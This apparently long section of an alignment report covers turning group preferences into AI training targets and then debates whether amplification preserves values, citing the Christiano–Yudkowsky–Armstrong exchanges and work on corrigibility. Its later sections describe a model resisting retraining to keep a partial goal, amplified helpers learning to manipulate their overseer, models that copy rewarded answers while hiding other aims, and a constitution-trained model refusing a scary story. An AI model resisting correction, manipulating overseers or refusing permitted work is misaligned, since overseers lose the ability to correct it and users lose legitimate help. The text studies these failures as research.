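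### Who is in the pool

A voting rule can combine only the preferences that someone has collected. Halpern and colleagues note that developers collect comparisons from a small subset of evaluators, and that reward models then have to generalise to everyone who will use the system. If the labellers are mostly young, for example, a better voting rule will summarise more faithfully what young people want, but it won't supply the missing preferences of older people.

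Some voting rules are more sensitive than others to the mix of judges. In the example, replacing two of every hundred judges could turn the majority for blunt criticism into a minority. Under Borda's rule, tactful criticism would keep winning until more than two thirds of the judges preferred bluntness. But a compromise between the groups in the pool can still be far from what an absent group would accept. Someone who labels a thousand comparisons also has a hundred times as many votes as someone who labels ten, unless the developer corrects for this.

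Excluding people who seem unreliable also changes whose judgements count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether labellers' responses always express preferences, since people may answer inconsistently when they have no settled opinion. In its experiments on PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points.

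Those labellers' inconsistent answers leaned systematically in one direction. If they had been answering at random, removing them should mostly have made the majority's view clearer. A developer who removes such labellers may be discarding noise, or the views of people who find the questions harder or more ambiguous than others do. Developers often exclude labellers as a routine step in cleaning the data, but the choice of whom to exclude can affect what a model learns to treat as harmful as much as the choice of voting rule can.

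## How agreements reached by groups become training targets

The voting rules in the previous section all treat people's preferences as fixed. The 51% who wanted blunt criticism of the novel and the 49% who wanted tact never had to explain their views to each other. Nobody looked for a reply both sides would accept, such as a kind one that still names the chapter's main weakness. A group can look for such a reply by exchanging reasons or working on a shared text, and a developer can then train a model on what the group accepts.

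A developer has to find text that a divided group will endorse and turn that text into a training signal. DeepMind has worked mainly on finding the text, while Anthropic and OpenAI have worked on using public input to decide how their assistants should behave.

### Predicting what each person will endorse

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write statements that small groups of people in the UK would agree with. The questions were mostly about policy, such as whether to renationalise the railways. Once the models had some training, the procedure went like this:

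1. Four or five people each wrote a short opinion on the question.
2. The language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate consensus statements.
3. A reward model read one person's opinion alongside one candidate and predicted how strongly that person would agree. It did this for every person and every candidate.
4. A formula combined the predictions for each candidate into one score, and the candidate with the highest score won.
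5. The participants rated winning statements for agreement and for quality, each on a seven-point scale.

Bakker and colleagues then trained both models on the ratings. The reward model learned from the agreement ratings which of two statements a person with a given opinion would prefer. The language model learned to imitate statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored the agreement ratings when choosing these examples because they wanted the model to keep proposing varied positions. Agreement therefore affects the result only when the reward model ranks the candidate statements.

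An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is reading it. This one gives a separate score for each person, so the disagreement remains visible until the formula combines the scores:

W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α)),

where u is a person's predicted agreement and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied members. When α is 0, W is the plain average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. When α is 1, the researchers use the geometric mean instead.

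Suppose three people's predicted scores are 6, 6 and 2 for one statement and 5, 4 and 4 for another. The first statement has a higher average (4.67 to 4.33), but the second has a higher geometric mean (4.31 to 4.16) and a higher minimum (4 to 2).

The researchers tried different values of α and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest level of agreement. Ranking by the average had already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. The choice of formula may matter less when a model can search for wording that everyone tolerates, at least in groups this small.

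### How well the statements did

Groups preferred the model's statements to those of a model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. Participants also rated the opinions written by other members of their group. They rated their favourite of the model's statements above their favourite of these opinions 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics left out of training. The opinions were fairly easy to beat, since their writers had not been trying to win agreement.

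Groups were divided on about half the questions they discussed. On 41% of those questions, everyone in the group at least mildly agreed with a statement the model wrote.

Ranking by predicted agreement explains only part of this success. In a statistical model of the agreement ratings, fine-tuning on high-quality statements had more than three times the effect of adding the ranking step (0.40 compared with 0.12). People may therefore have preferred the statements partly because they were better written. Bakker and colleagues admit they don't know exactly why people liked them.

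In one of their examples, about speed limits, one person wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another thought the limits were mainly fine, and a third wanted to reduce only some of them. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate, and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. Its statement included the first person's reasons but not their proposal to lower the limits.

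### Members who were left out

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on who was in the group. For some statements, they gave the model the opinions of only three or four of the five members, without telling anyone. All five then rated these statements.

The members whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with the statements less, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated their quality about as highly as the others did. This is good evidence that the model used the opinions it received rather than just writing something sensible that anyone would accept.

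The same result suggests that an assistant trained on a group's agreement may not suit people outside the group as well. The people left out had answered the same question in the same session, but the statement still suited them less well, and most of an assistant's users will never have been in the group. The effect was modest, though, and leaving someone out probably matters less if another member holds a similar opinion.

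### The Habermas machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this approach into the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It also uses one model to write group statements and another to predict who will endorse them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains that the system combines predicted rankings with a voting rule to choose a statement. Participants then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write new ones.

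In a large study in the UK, more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The competing statements came from human mediators, so 56% is a respectable result, though not an overwhelming one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the other findings:

- Statements revised after criticism won more approval, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort that participants had spent.
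- Groups were less divided at the end than at the start.
- The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minorities more than that.

Division may have fallen because people learned something from one another, or just because they moved towards the text in front of them. The machine supplies no facts about the issue, because its designers intended it for people who are already informed. In the debate experiment described earlier, discussion made judges more confident but no more accurate.

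Others object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never argued that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the choice of training data, optimisation target and voting rule each builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

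*Habermolt* (2026), which proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, mentions two ways to avoid reducing a group to one text. The online platform Polis maps where people agree and disagree, and Fish and colleagues (2025) select several statements that together represent the range of opinions proportionally. *Habermolt* also points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

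### Turning public votes into principles

A statement from the Habermas machine is meant for the group that produced it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had a method for training an assistant on written principles, called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. The model produces pairs of responses, and an AI judge picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices train a reward model, as human comparisons do in RLHF.

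*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) took its principles from the public. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on 21 statements from the researchers and on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

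Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and it found two. The researchers scored each statement by "group-aware consensus", which with two groups is

(chance that a member of group A agrees) × (chance that a member of group B agrees).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 98% of A and 70% of B agree with a statement, about 89% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, even though it has less support overall.

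*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, which is partly fair. The score protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough for Polis to identify as a group, but the majority can still outvote dissenters scattered across both groups.

The researchers chose the cut-off to include 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions. About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

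Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Result for the public model, compared with the standard one |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and mathematics | Practically equal |
| Social bias | Less biased on all nine dimensions |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people | No significant difference |
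| Harmlessness, as judged by people | Slightly worse, and only just significant |

The researchers think the public model matched people's political opinions less well because it more often declined to give an opinion. It was more likely to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the standard model didn't take a position.

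Huang and colleagues describe the public's votes as showing high consensus and little polarisation. But the constitution includes many statements that few people would oppose, such as that an AI should be fair or friendly. Participants also voted on statements that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups to be included. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

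*Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that looking for principles nobody can object to tends to produce weak ones. A commenter replies that even a small set of shared values would be worth having if it included not killing everyone. Both points seem right, since a broad consensus can rule out the worst behaviour without helping much with the disputes that made people want a public process.

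### Endorsing a rule and endorsing what it does

Participants voted on rules without seeing examples of how a model might apply them. One of the resulting principles was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers later asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Some people who voted for the rule may have wanted the model to refuse such requests, but others were probably thinking of threats, and a vote on the wording doesn't show which they meant.

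Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that more data would make it smarter. The standard model replied that it couldn't learn or improve over time. The researchers treat the difference as a sign that the public model had absorbed its constitution. But people can want an AI system to learn from its mistakes without wanting it to boast about learning.

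In a third example, the researchers asked the public model whether it agreed with its principle against giving information without high confidence. It said it agreed about accuracy, then warned against withholding information "simply due to lower confidence". The researchers described this answer as agreement, but it is closer to a rejection of the principle than that description suggests.

Such examples can't show how often the problem occurs. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The lower bias scores are encouraging, but they measure only one kind of behaviour that the constitution should affect. To learn whether participants endorse the result, developers would have to show it to them.

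### Starting with behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Spec.

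A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

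OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

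The company's internal reviewers made the final decisions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, lists the main outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as it isn't manipulative.
- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting.
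- Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

A good argument for the second decision is that participants judged one prompt at a time, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received personalised propaganda. Still, the public only advised OpenAI, which kept the power to decide which preferences became rules and said it was less likely to change the rules with the highest priority.

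People who judge behaviour don't have to guess what a rule will do, but someone then has to guess which rule explains their judgements. OpenAI had participants judge behaviour but didn't show them its final proposals, and it says that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Anthropic had participants endorse text but didn't check the resulting behaviour with them. A process that checked both could still lead to behaviour that participants didn't expect, because no set of examples covers every situation.

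### Keeping the reasons

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, keeps more of what participants said. It publishes the criteria that people in the 2025 study wrote and rated for particular prompts. Ratings ran from −10 for something a response should avoid to 10 for something it should do. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the response should not add moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and for this question it includes neither of those two. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases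 of the dominant perspectives among participants.

To test the criteria, they had 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. Both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. Pruning therefore made almost no difference by this measure, but a measure based on the whole crowd can't show much about what dissenters lost. The researchers present the dataset as a tool for examining models' behaviour and people's disagreements, and did not train a model on it in this test.

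### A minority with a good objection

The public constitution includes a preference for "clear and concise answers". Suppose 5% of participants are pharmacists who correctly object that short answers about medicines leave out dangerous interactions, while the other 95% have never thought about this problem.

If the pharmacists are spread across the two Polis groups, their objection hardly affects the score. Suppose 98% of the other participants support the rule but only 10% of the pharmacists do. About 94% of each group agrees, so the score is 0.88 and the rule passes easily. But if Polis had put the pharmacists in a third group because of their votes on other statements, the same objection would have lowered the score to 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.10, or about 0.10, and blocked the rule.

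Suppose a five-person group uses the method of Bakker and colleagues, and four members rate the rule 7 while a pharmacist rates it 1, for an average of 5.8. A version with an exception for medicines wins if everyone rates it 6. But if the other four find the exception fussy and rate that version 5, it averages only 5.4 even with a 7 from the pharmacist, and the original wins. The result depends on how much the exception annoys the others. Choosing the statement with the highest minimum score would keep the exception, but it would also keep a false warning about vaccines if one member demanded it.

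The pharmacist has a better chance with the Habermas machine, because a written critique can explain the danger and the revised statements tend to give minority views extra weight. The other members might well accept the exception once they understood the reason. But the machine does not check whether a critique is true, so a confident but mistaken objection could also win an exception. Bakker and colleagues also say they did not train their model for factual accuracy, although the statements they reviewed by hand were broadly accurate.

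Agreement reached in this way is also weaker evidence of truth than the same number of independent votes. Condorcet's theorem relies on people making independent errors. A mediator that keeps revising a text until people stop objecting can produce unanimity whether or not the text is true.

A developer could therefore have experts check the factual claims behind an objection before anyone votes on what to do about it. That would probably be enough for the pharmacists, because most people don't want dangerous advice. But it wouldn't settle an objection based on values, such as a religious minority's complaint about how a model discusses their beliefs. A proportional set of statements could at least keep that complaint on record, but the model still has to answer questions about those beliefs, and someone has to decide whether the complaint should affect the answers.

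## Whether the group's answer keeps its members' values and intent

People who negotiate a statement can read it before they accept it. But researchers designed amplification and debate for questions whose answers nobody can fully check, so users would have to trust that the process had preserved the judges' aims. The most detailed argument that it would do so is about amplification with one person, and groups whose members want different things raise further problems.

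### The argument for preservation

The argument resembles a proof by induction, in which a starting point and a repeatable step together cover every later case. With H as the person and X as the model, it goes like this:

1. H is trying to do the right thing.
2. If H directs copies of X that are trying to help, the whole team is still trying to do the right thing.
3. A model that learns to match the team's answers inherits the team's aim.
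4. That model replaces X, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses an AI personal assistant as its example. A person asks one copy of the assistant to schedule a client's meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the client's budget. Each copy behaves as a human assistant would, so there is reason to hope that the team will too. The next model then learns from the team by a "narrow" method such as imitation, which should introduce no new behaviour. The post presents both claims, about the team and about the training, as assumptions, not results.

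The chain could be fairly short. If H consults five copies at a time, eleven perfect rounds would produce a model that matches a team of more than 12 million people. But if the aim has an independent 99% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 90% chance of surviving all eleven. If the chance per round is 90%, the overall chance falls to 31%.

### Whether the person starts with the right aim

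Even if we trust H, amplification uses H in an unusual way. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky understood the proposal to have each imitated person work for at most a day, because developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month.

People who work briefly and alone may not act on their considered values. Suppose someone has 15 minutes to decide whether a cheaper transit design justifies longer journeys for night workers. They may go with the first consideration that comes to mind, and think differently after a week or a conversation with a night worker. X would learn the hurried judgement, and later rounds would build on it.

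In his replies alongside Yudkowsky's text, Christiano says he thinks that even people with little time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. However, later rounds will correct the judgement about night workers only if someone asks about it again. More thinking also helps only if the person's values settle as they think.

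Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, doubts that human preferences would settle in a principled way. He considers them underdefined, contradictory and easy to manipulate, so he thinks H will resolve many contradictions more or less at random while working on something else. Some values could disappear because H didn't remember them at the key moment. Or H might endorse friendship without defining it in enough detail, and the resulting world might have an empty ritual in its place.

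Christiano replied that he didn't immediately see why inconsistent values in particular were a problem, and suspected a misunderstanding. His position makes sense if the helpers' job is to keep H in control, because H can then leave a contradiction unresolved. But some decisions can't wait. For example, a city has to either run the night buses or not.

Good intentions may not be enough either. Armstrong imagines himself as H in the middle of the process, worried about the people who will direct later, more powerful systems. He might tell his helpers to manipulate those people towards decisions he considers right, and believe that doing so was moral. The next model would then learn to manipulate people.

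Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's post, accepted that the scheme depends on H trying to help the user and keep the user in control, rather than pursuing H's own values. It would not work if H were a religious fanatic. Developers can choose and instruct the people they use, so this is probably the easiest part of the argument to secure, at least against deliberate misuse.

### Whether well-meaning helpers make a well-meaning team

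Armstrong's main objection is that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept, because whether a system is aligned depends on what it can do. A spam filter may serve its users well as long as it can't influence which messages people send. If T(n) is the set of tasks that model X(n) attempts and P(n) is the set of policies it can choose from, he agrees that some process could probably guarantee this:

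if X(n) is aligned on T(n) using P(n), then X(n + 1) is also aligned on T(n) using P(n).

But amplification needs X(n + 1) to be aligned on the harder tasks T(n + 1), using the wider range of policies P(n + 1), and good behaviour on the old tasks is only weak evidence that it will be.

A defender could require each system to act acceptably and also to judge the next system well, including that system's ability to judge the one after it. This property does carry over from round to round, but it is much harder to establish. A helper that has only scheduled meetings may not know what to check in a system that will run the client's company.

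H also depends heavily on the helpers' summaries and predictions. Armstrong compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers, who can push him towards any decision by choosing how to describe it. A bias shared by all the ministers would be enough, even if they didn't conspire. If H runs several copies of X and stops as soon as one suggests a plan H likes, training favours whatever wins H's approval fastest. Armstrong expects that within a few rounds the models could become extremely good at manipulating H.

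Harmless steps can also combine badly without any manipulation. In an example from *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, an AI agent has to book a restaurant for a group. If it asks people for their preferred restaurants, finds one that suits everybody, and then books a table, it makes one reservation. But it could instead book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everybody. If six people each named four different restaurants, it would make 24 reservations.

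The paper uses the term "part-to-complete generalisation" for the hypothesis that aligned parts will lead to an aligned whole. It argues that this probably holds to some extent but needs testing. Proposed safeguards include limiting how a model may combine the parts and having a human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution.

Yudkowsky objects that a large number of good people could each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, and their goodness would have no influence on what it does. He compares this to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and so gives fluent replies without understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky points out that this person couldn't use the replies to order the food they like.

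He asks how people who start with only arithmetic, and have one day to learn algebra before someone else takes over, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks that requires calculus. If they managed it by following rules they didn't understand, they couldn't tell whether the invention was serving good or bad ends.

Christiano replies that he never argued that a system with aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. His plan is to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. He agrees that aligned agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together, in which case "we're back to square one". He thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether people can split up hard thinking, and that experiments could help settle it.

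The experiments on trained delegation in an earlier section don't settle whether anyone's values survive, because they measured only success on tasks. Researchers could vary how long each person works. A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece finds it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could replace one scientist working for a year, because each would have time to absorb what the others had learned. The commenter is much more sceptical about scientists who have ten minutes each, because the knowledge would then exist only in the arrangement of people and not in anybody's head. If that is right, longer shifts would help preserve people's aims but make each training example more expensive.

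### Drift and misleading arguments

A person's values can also change during the process. Wei Dai points out that an assistant that tries to clarify what someone wants will probably influence what they want. People may welcome some of this influence, such as learning a relevant fact, but it is hard to define which kinds they would approve of. Armstrong suspects that every way of summarising a question for H may change H's preferences somewhat. If the helpers always list the costs of night buses before the benefits, H may gradually care less about night workers without deciding to.

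Wei Dai and others also worry about inputs that would corrupt anyone who read them, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a threat. The first person to be convinced could pass the argument on to others in the tree. Suppose each member of a team of 781 has an independent one in a thousand chance of coming across such an argument. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^781 ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

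From the bottom of that tree, the argument could reach the person at the top in four messages.

A possible defence is to limit people to very short messages, in the hope that harmful arguments are too complicated to fit. But people who see only tiny fragments are less likely to understand what they are helping to do, which makes Yudkowsky's objection stronger. In the comments on Yudkowsky's piece, Christiano lists the pressures he still has to deal with, including ideas that spread because they are good at spreading. He says he is struggling with these pressures but believes there are plausible approaches.

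### Copying answers without copying aims

Training compares a model's answers with the team's but does not directly check why the model gives them. As with RLHF, a model that has only learned which answers get rewarded can therefore look the same as one that is trying to help, until it meets a situation where getting rewarded and helping require different actions.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it to check that it works, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory in a way that transmits mobile phone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because developers can easily reward a program for doing X but can't easily reward it for doing X and nothing else that is harmful.

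Exact imitation would solve this problem, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Yudkowsky considers this the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme, but he argues that imitating someone perfectly is usually harder than outperforming them. For example, beating the Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A model that could imitate people perfectly would therefore already be very powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe.

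Whether an imperfect imitation can be trusted depends a lot on the type of error. Yudkowsky would trust a model exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent. He would not trust a model merely because people couldn't tell it apart from Christiano, since it could still do anything harmful that people can't detect.

Christiano agrees that he can't rely on perfect imitation. He wants a poor imitation to be incompetent without being harmful, and hopes to achieve this in two ways. One is "informed oversight", in which a smarter overseer checks a weaker model's actions with some access to the model's internal workings. The other is to develop techniques that identify the situations in which a model would behave worst. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

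An earlier idea was to train around a million different models to predict what H would do, compare their predictions, consult the real H when they disagreed, and discard the models that predicted badly. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the work a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the scheme useless. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about this approach.

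These measures make the argument for preservation more credible, but it no longer assumes that the model inherits the team's aim just by matching its answers. The team also has to look for hidden aims, and much of its ability to do so comes from copies of the previous model. If one round goes wrong without anyone noticing, the checks in the next round may be less reliable too.

A model may also resist training before it has fully learned what people want. Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a partly learned goal often gives an AI system a reason to avoid further changes, because keeping the goal usually helps the system achieve it. Suppose a personal assistant has learned to save its client money but not yet to protect the client's time. More training would make it spend money to save time, so if it cared only about saving money, it would have a reason to resist.

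### Corrigibility as an easier target

A corrigible AI system accepts correction. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for a system that should also help people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control of their resources.

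Christiano argues that corrigibility is easier to learn and preserve than a full set of values. A system doesn't need to know much about H to predict that H wants the off button to work and doesn't want to be lied to. Even if its idea of H's preferences is slightly wrong, it can tell that H would want that idea to improve, so it would try to build successors that serve H better rather than ones that share its mistakes. Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems that start close enough to it tend to become more corrigible.

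A simple formula can illustrate this. Let e(n) be the amount of distortion after n rounds. Each round adds new distortion d and leaves a share c of the existing distortion:

e(n + 1) = c × e(n) + d.

If d is 1 and there is no distortion at the start, the results after eleven rounds are as follows.

| Effect of each round on existing distortion | c | Distortion after eleven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of it | 0.5 | 2 |
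| Leaves it as it is | 1 | 11 |
| Makes it 20% worse | 1.2 | 32 |

In these terms, Christiano claims that corrigibility keeps c below 1. The formula is only an illustration, and it treats distortion as a single number when people's values can change in many ways. But it explains why he is less worried by small errors than his critics are. If he is right, H could start with confused values, and the process could still keep H able to sort them out.

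Christiano warns that if the system accepts correction only because it shares H's long-term goals, a slight difference between its goals and H's could turn it into an adversary. He wants the system to accept correction because H prefers it to. He also acknowledges that learned corrigibility isn't enough to protect against rare failures. A model can leave the basin in one step if, after years of behaving well, it encounters an input that makes it stop cooperating.

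Wei Dai thought that the apparent advantage of corrigibility over values might not be real, and that learning corrigibility could be as hard and as sensitive to errors as learning values. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argues that beyond a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what people value. This seems right for some parts of Christiano's broad definition. A system can switch off when told to without knowing much about H, but to keep H properly informed about a thousand-page transit plan, it has to know which details H would care about.

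In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano agreed that if corrigibility is a useful concept, it has "definitely not been pinned down yet". He added that no known training method would reliably produce it. In 2017 he had given around 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

According to Hudson, earlier work hadn't specified any goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without sacrificing performance. The system predicts its rewards as if it could prevent changes to its goals without losing any reward. If it chooses actions using those predictions, it should gain nothing by actually trying to prevent changes. This gives developers a kind of goal to aim for, but they would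 still have to get a model to adopt it.

### When majorities accept the parts and reject the whole

The argument so far has mostly been about copies of one person. When several people are involved, the group's answer can go against what most of them think, even if every helper is honest and every copy is perfect. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

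Suppose three judges have to decide whether a city should build a new railway line. They agree that the city should build it only if two claims are true. P is that enough people would use the line, and Q is that construction would not be too disruptive for residents.

| Judge | P: enough passengers | Q: acceptable disruption | P and Q: build the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
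| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the judges vote on P and Q separately and a computer combines the results, the answer is to build the line. If they vote directly on whether to build it, the answer is no.

As with majority cycles, a better voting rule can't completely solve the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can always turn consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent group judgements if it treats all judges alike and handles every claim the same way.

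Such conflicts may be fairly common. If each of three judges has an independent 70% chance of accepting each claim, majorities accept P and accept Q but reject "P and Q" about 13% of the time. The gap between support for the claims and support for the conclusion can be larger in longer arguments. If 90% of a large group accept each of ten claims, and people's doubts about different claims are unrelated, only about 35% accept all ten, and the rest reject the conclusion.

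List and Pettit were writing about groups of people such as courts and committees, so applying their result to amplification is an inference. A tree of copies of one person might avoid the problem if the copies agree. But if a developer had different people vote on each subquestion, for example to remove random errors, the tree would settle P and Q separately and could return an answer that most of the people reject. The same could happen if different panels judged different parts of a debate.

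Splitting the question isn't always worse, though. Suppose P and Q are both factual, and each judge has an independent 70% chance of being right about each.

| The facts | Right answer | Correct when judges vote on each claim | Correct when judges vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | Build | 61% | 49% |
| Only one is true | Don't build | 83% | 89% |
| Neither is true | Don't build | 95% | 98% |

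With separate votes, a group is better at recognising a good project but also approves more bad ones. For factual questions, a developer could choose the method by which mistake would be worse.

This reasoning works less well when one of the claims is a value judgement. How much disruption is too much depends on what people care about, so the combined answer may not be correct in any sense that would justify overruling two of the three judges. A simple precaution is to show the judges the combined conclusion before training a model on it. Even if they can't check a complicated plan, they can say whether it conflicts with something important to them. A disagreement between the two methods would at least identify cases that need discussion.

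### Three standards of success

Whether a recommendation to build the line would betray Ben and Chloe depends on what the group's answer is supposed to achieve. There are at least three possible standards:

- **Current judgement:** the answer each judge would give now.
- **Considered judgement:** the answer each judge would give after reflection.
- **Fair process:** an answer each judge can accept as fairly reached, even if they disagree with it.

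The main methods aim at different standards.

| Method | Main standard | How it can fail a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Current judgement | The majority outvotes them, or the model learns an answer they would soon regret |
| Amplification | Considered judgement | Their values drift, or nobody sees how the parts fit together |
| Debate | Considered judgement | A persuasive but false argument convinces them |

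Amplification is meant to capture considered judgement, since HCH represents what a person would conclude with unlimited time to think. Debate is meant to capture what a judge would decide after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Pooling records what people think when asked. If their answers differ, no single answer can match all of theirs, so the case for pooling depends on whether the voting rule is fair. Negotiated statements are a more direct attempt at a fair process, but agreement ratings, including those from the members Bakker and colleagues left out, mainly measure current judgement.

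An answer can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose Chloe doubts that the railway would have enough passengers, but would change her mind if she read the latest forecasts. A model trained on her first answer would fail to reflect her considered judgement, but a model that predicted her change of mind and acted on it would override what she is currently asking for. A model trying to do what she wants would normally show her the forecasts and let her decide.

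Considered judgement is also hard to measure because it may depend on how people reflect. Chloe might support the line if she reads the forecasts first, but oppose it if she first talks to residents who would lose their homes. Researchers could test for this by giving groups of similar people the same material in different orders and comparing their final views. If the order changes those views, there is no single considered judgement for amplification to approximate, even for one person.

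People may also continue to disagree after as much reflection as they like, as Irving and Askell expect. Perfect amplification of Ana, Ben and Chloe would then produce three different well-considered answers about the railway, so the judges would also need a fair process for reaching a decision. Researchers could ask people whether they accept a process before they know its result, and then ask the losing side whether they would use it again. A process that people accept as fair can still produce a false or harmful answer, so researchers would also need to check the facts.

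### What a dissenting judge can do

Suppose Ben helps train a model and later finds that it recommends projects he considers far too disruptive. Changing his own judgements would achieve little, because if he is one of 1,000 people with equal votes, his vote on a question moves the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. He could exaggerate his objections, but other judges could exaggerate theirs too.

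With amplification, Ben could reject a bad answer if he were at the top of the tree and noticed the problem. If he were lower down, he might see only a question about noise levels and never find out how his answer was used. A judge in a debate can rule against an argument, but a reward model trained on many people's verdicts would decide most debates.

A corrigible model gives Ben a remedy only if it accepts correction from the right people. One exchange in the comments on *Corrigibility* is about an AI system that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct the system alone, that party could escape the treaty. One suggestion is to let a judiciary correct the system, but then someone has to decide how to set up the judiciary.

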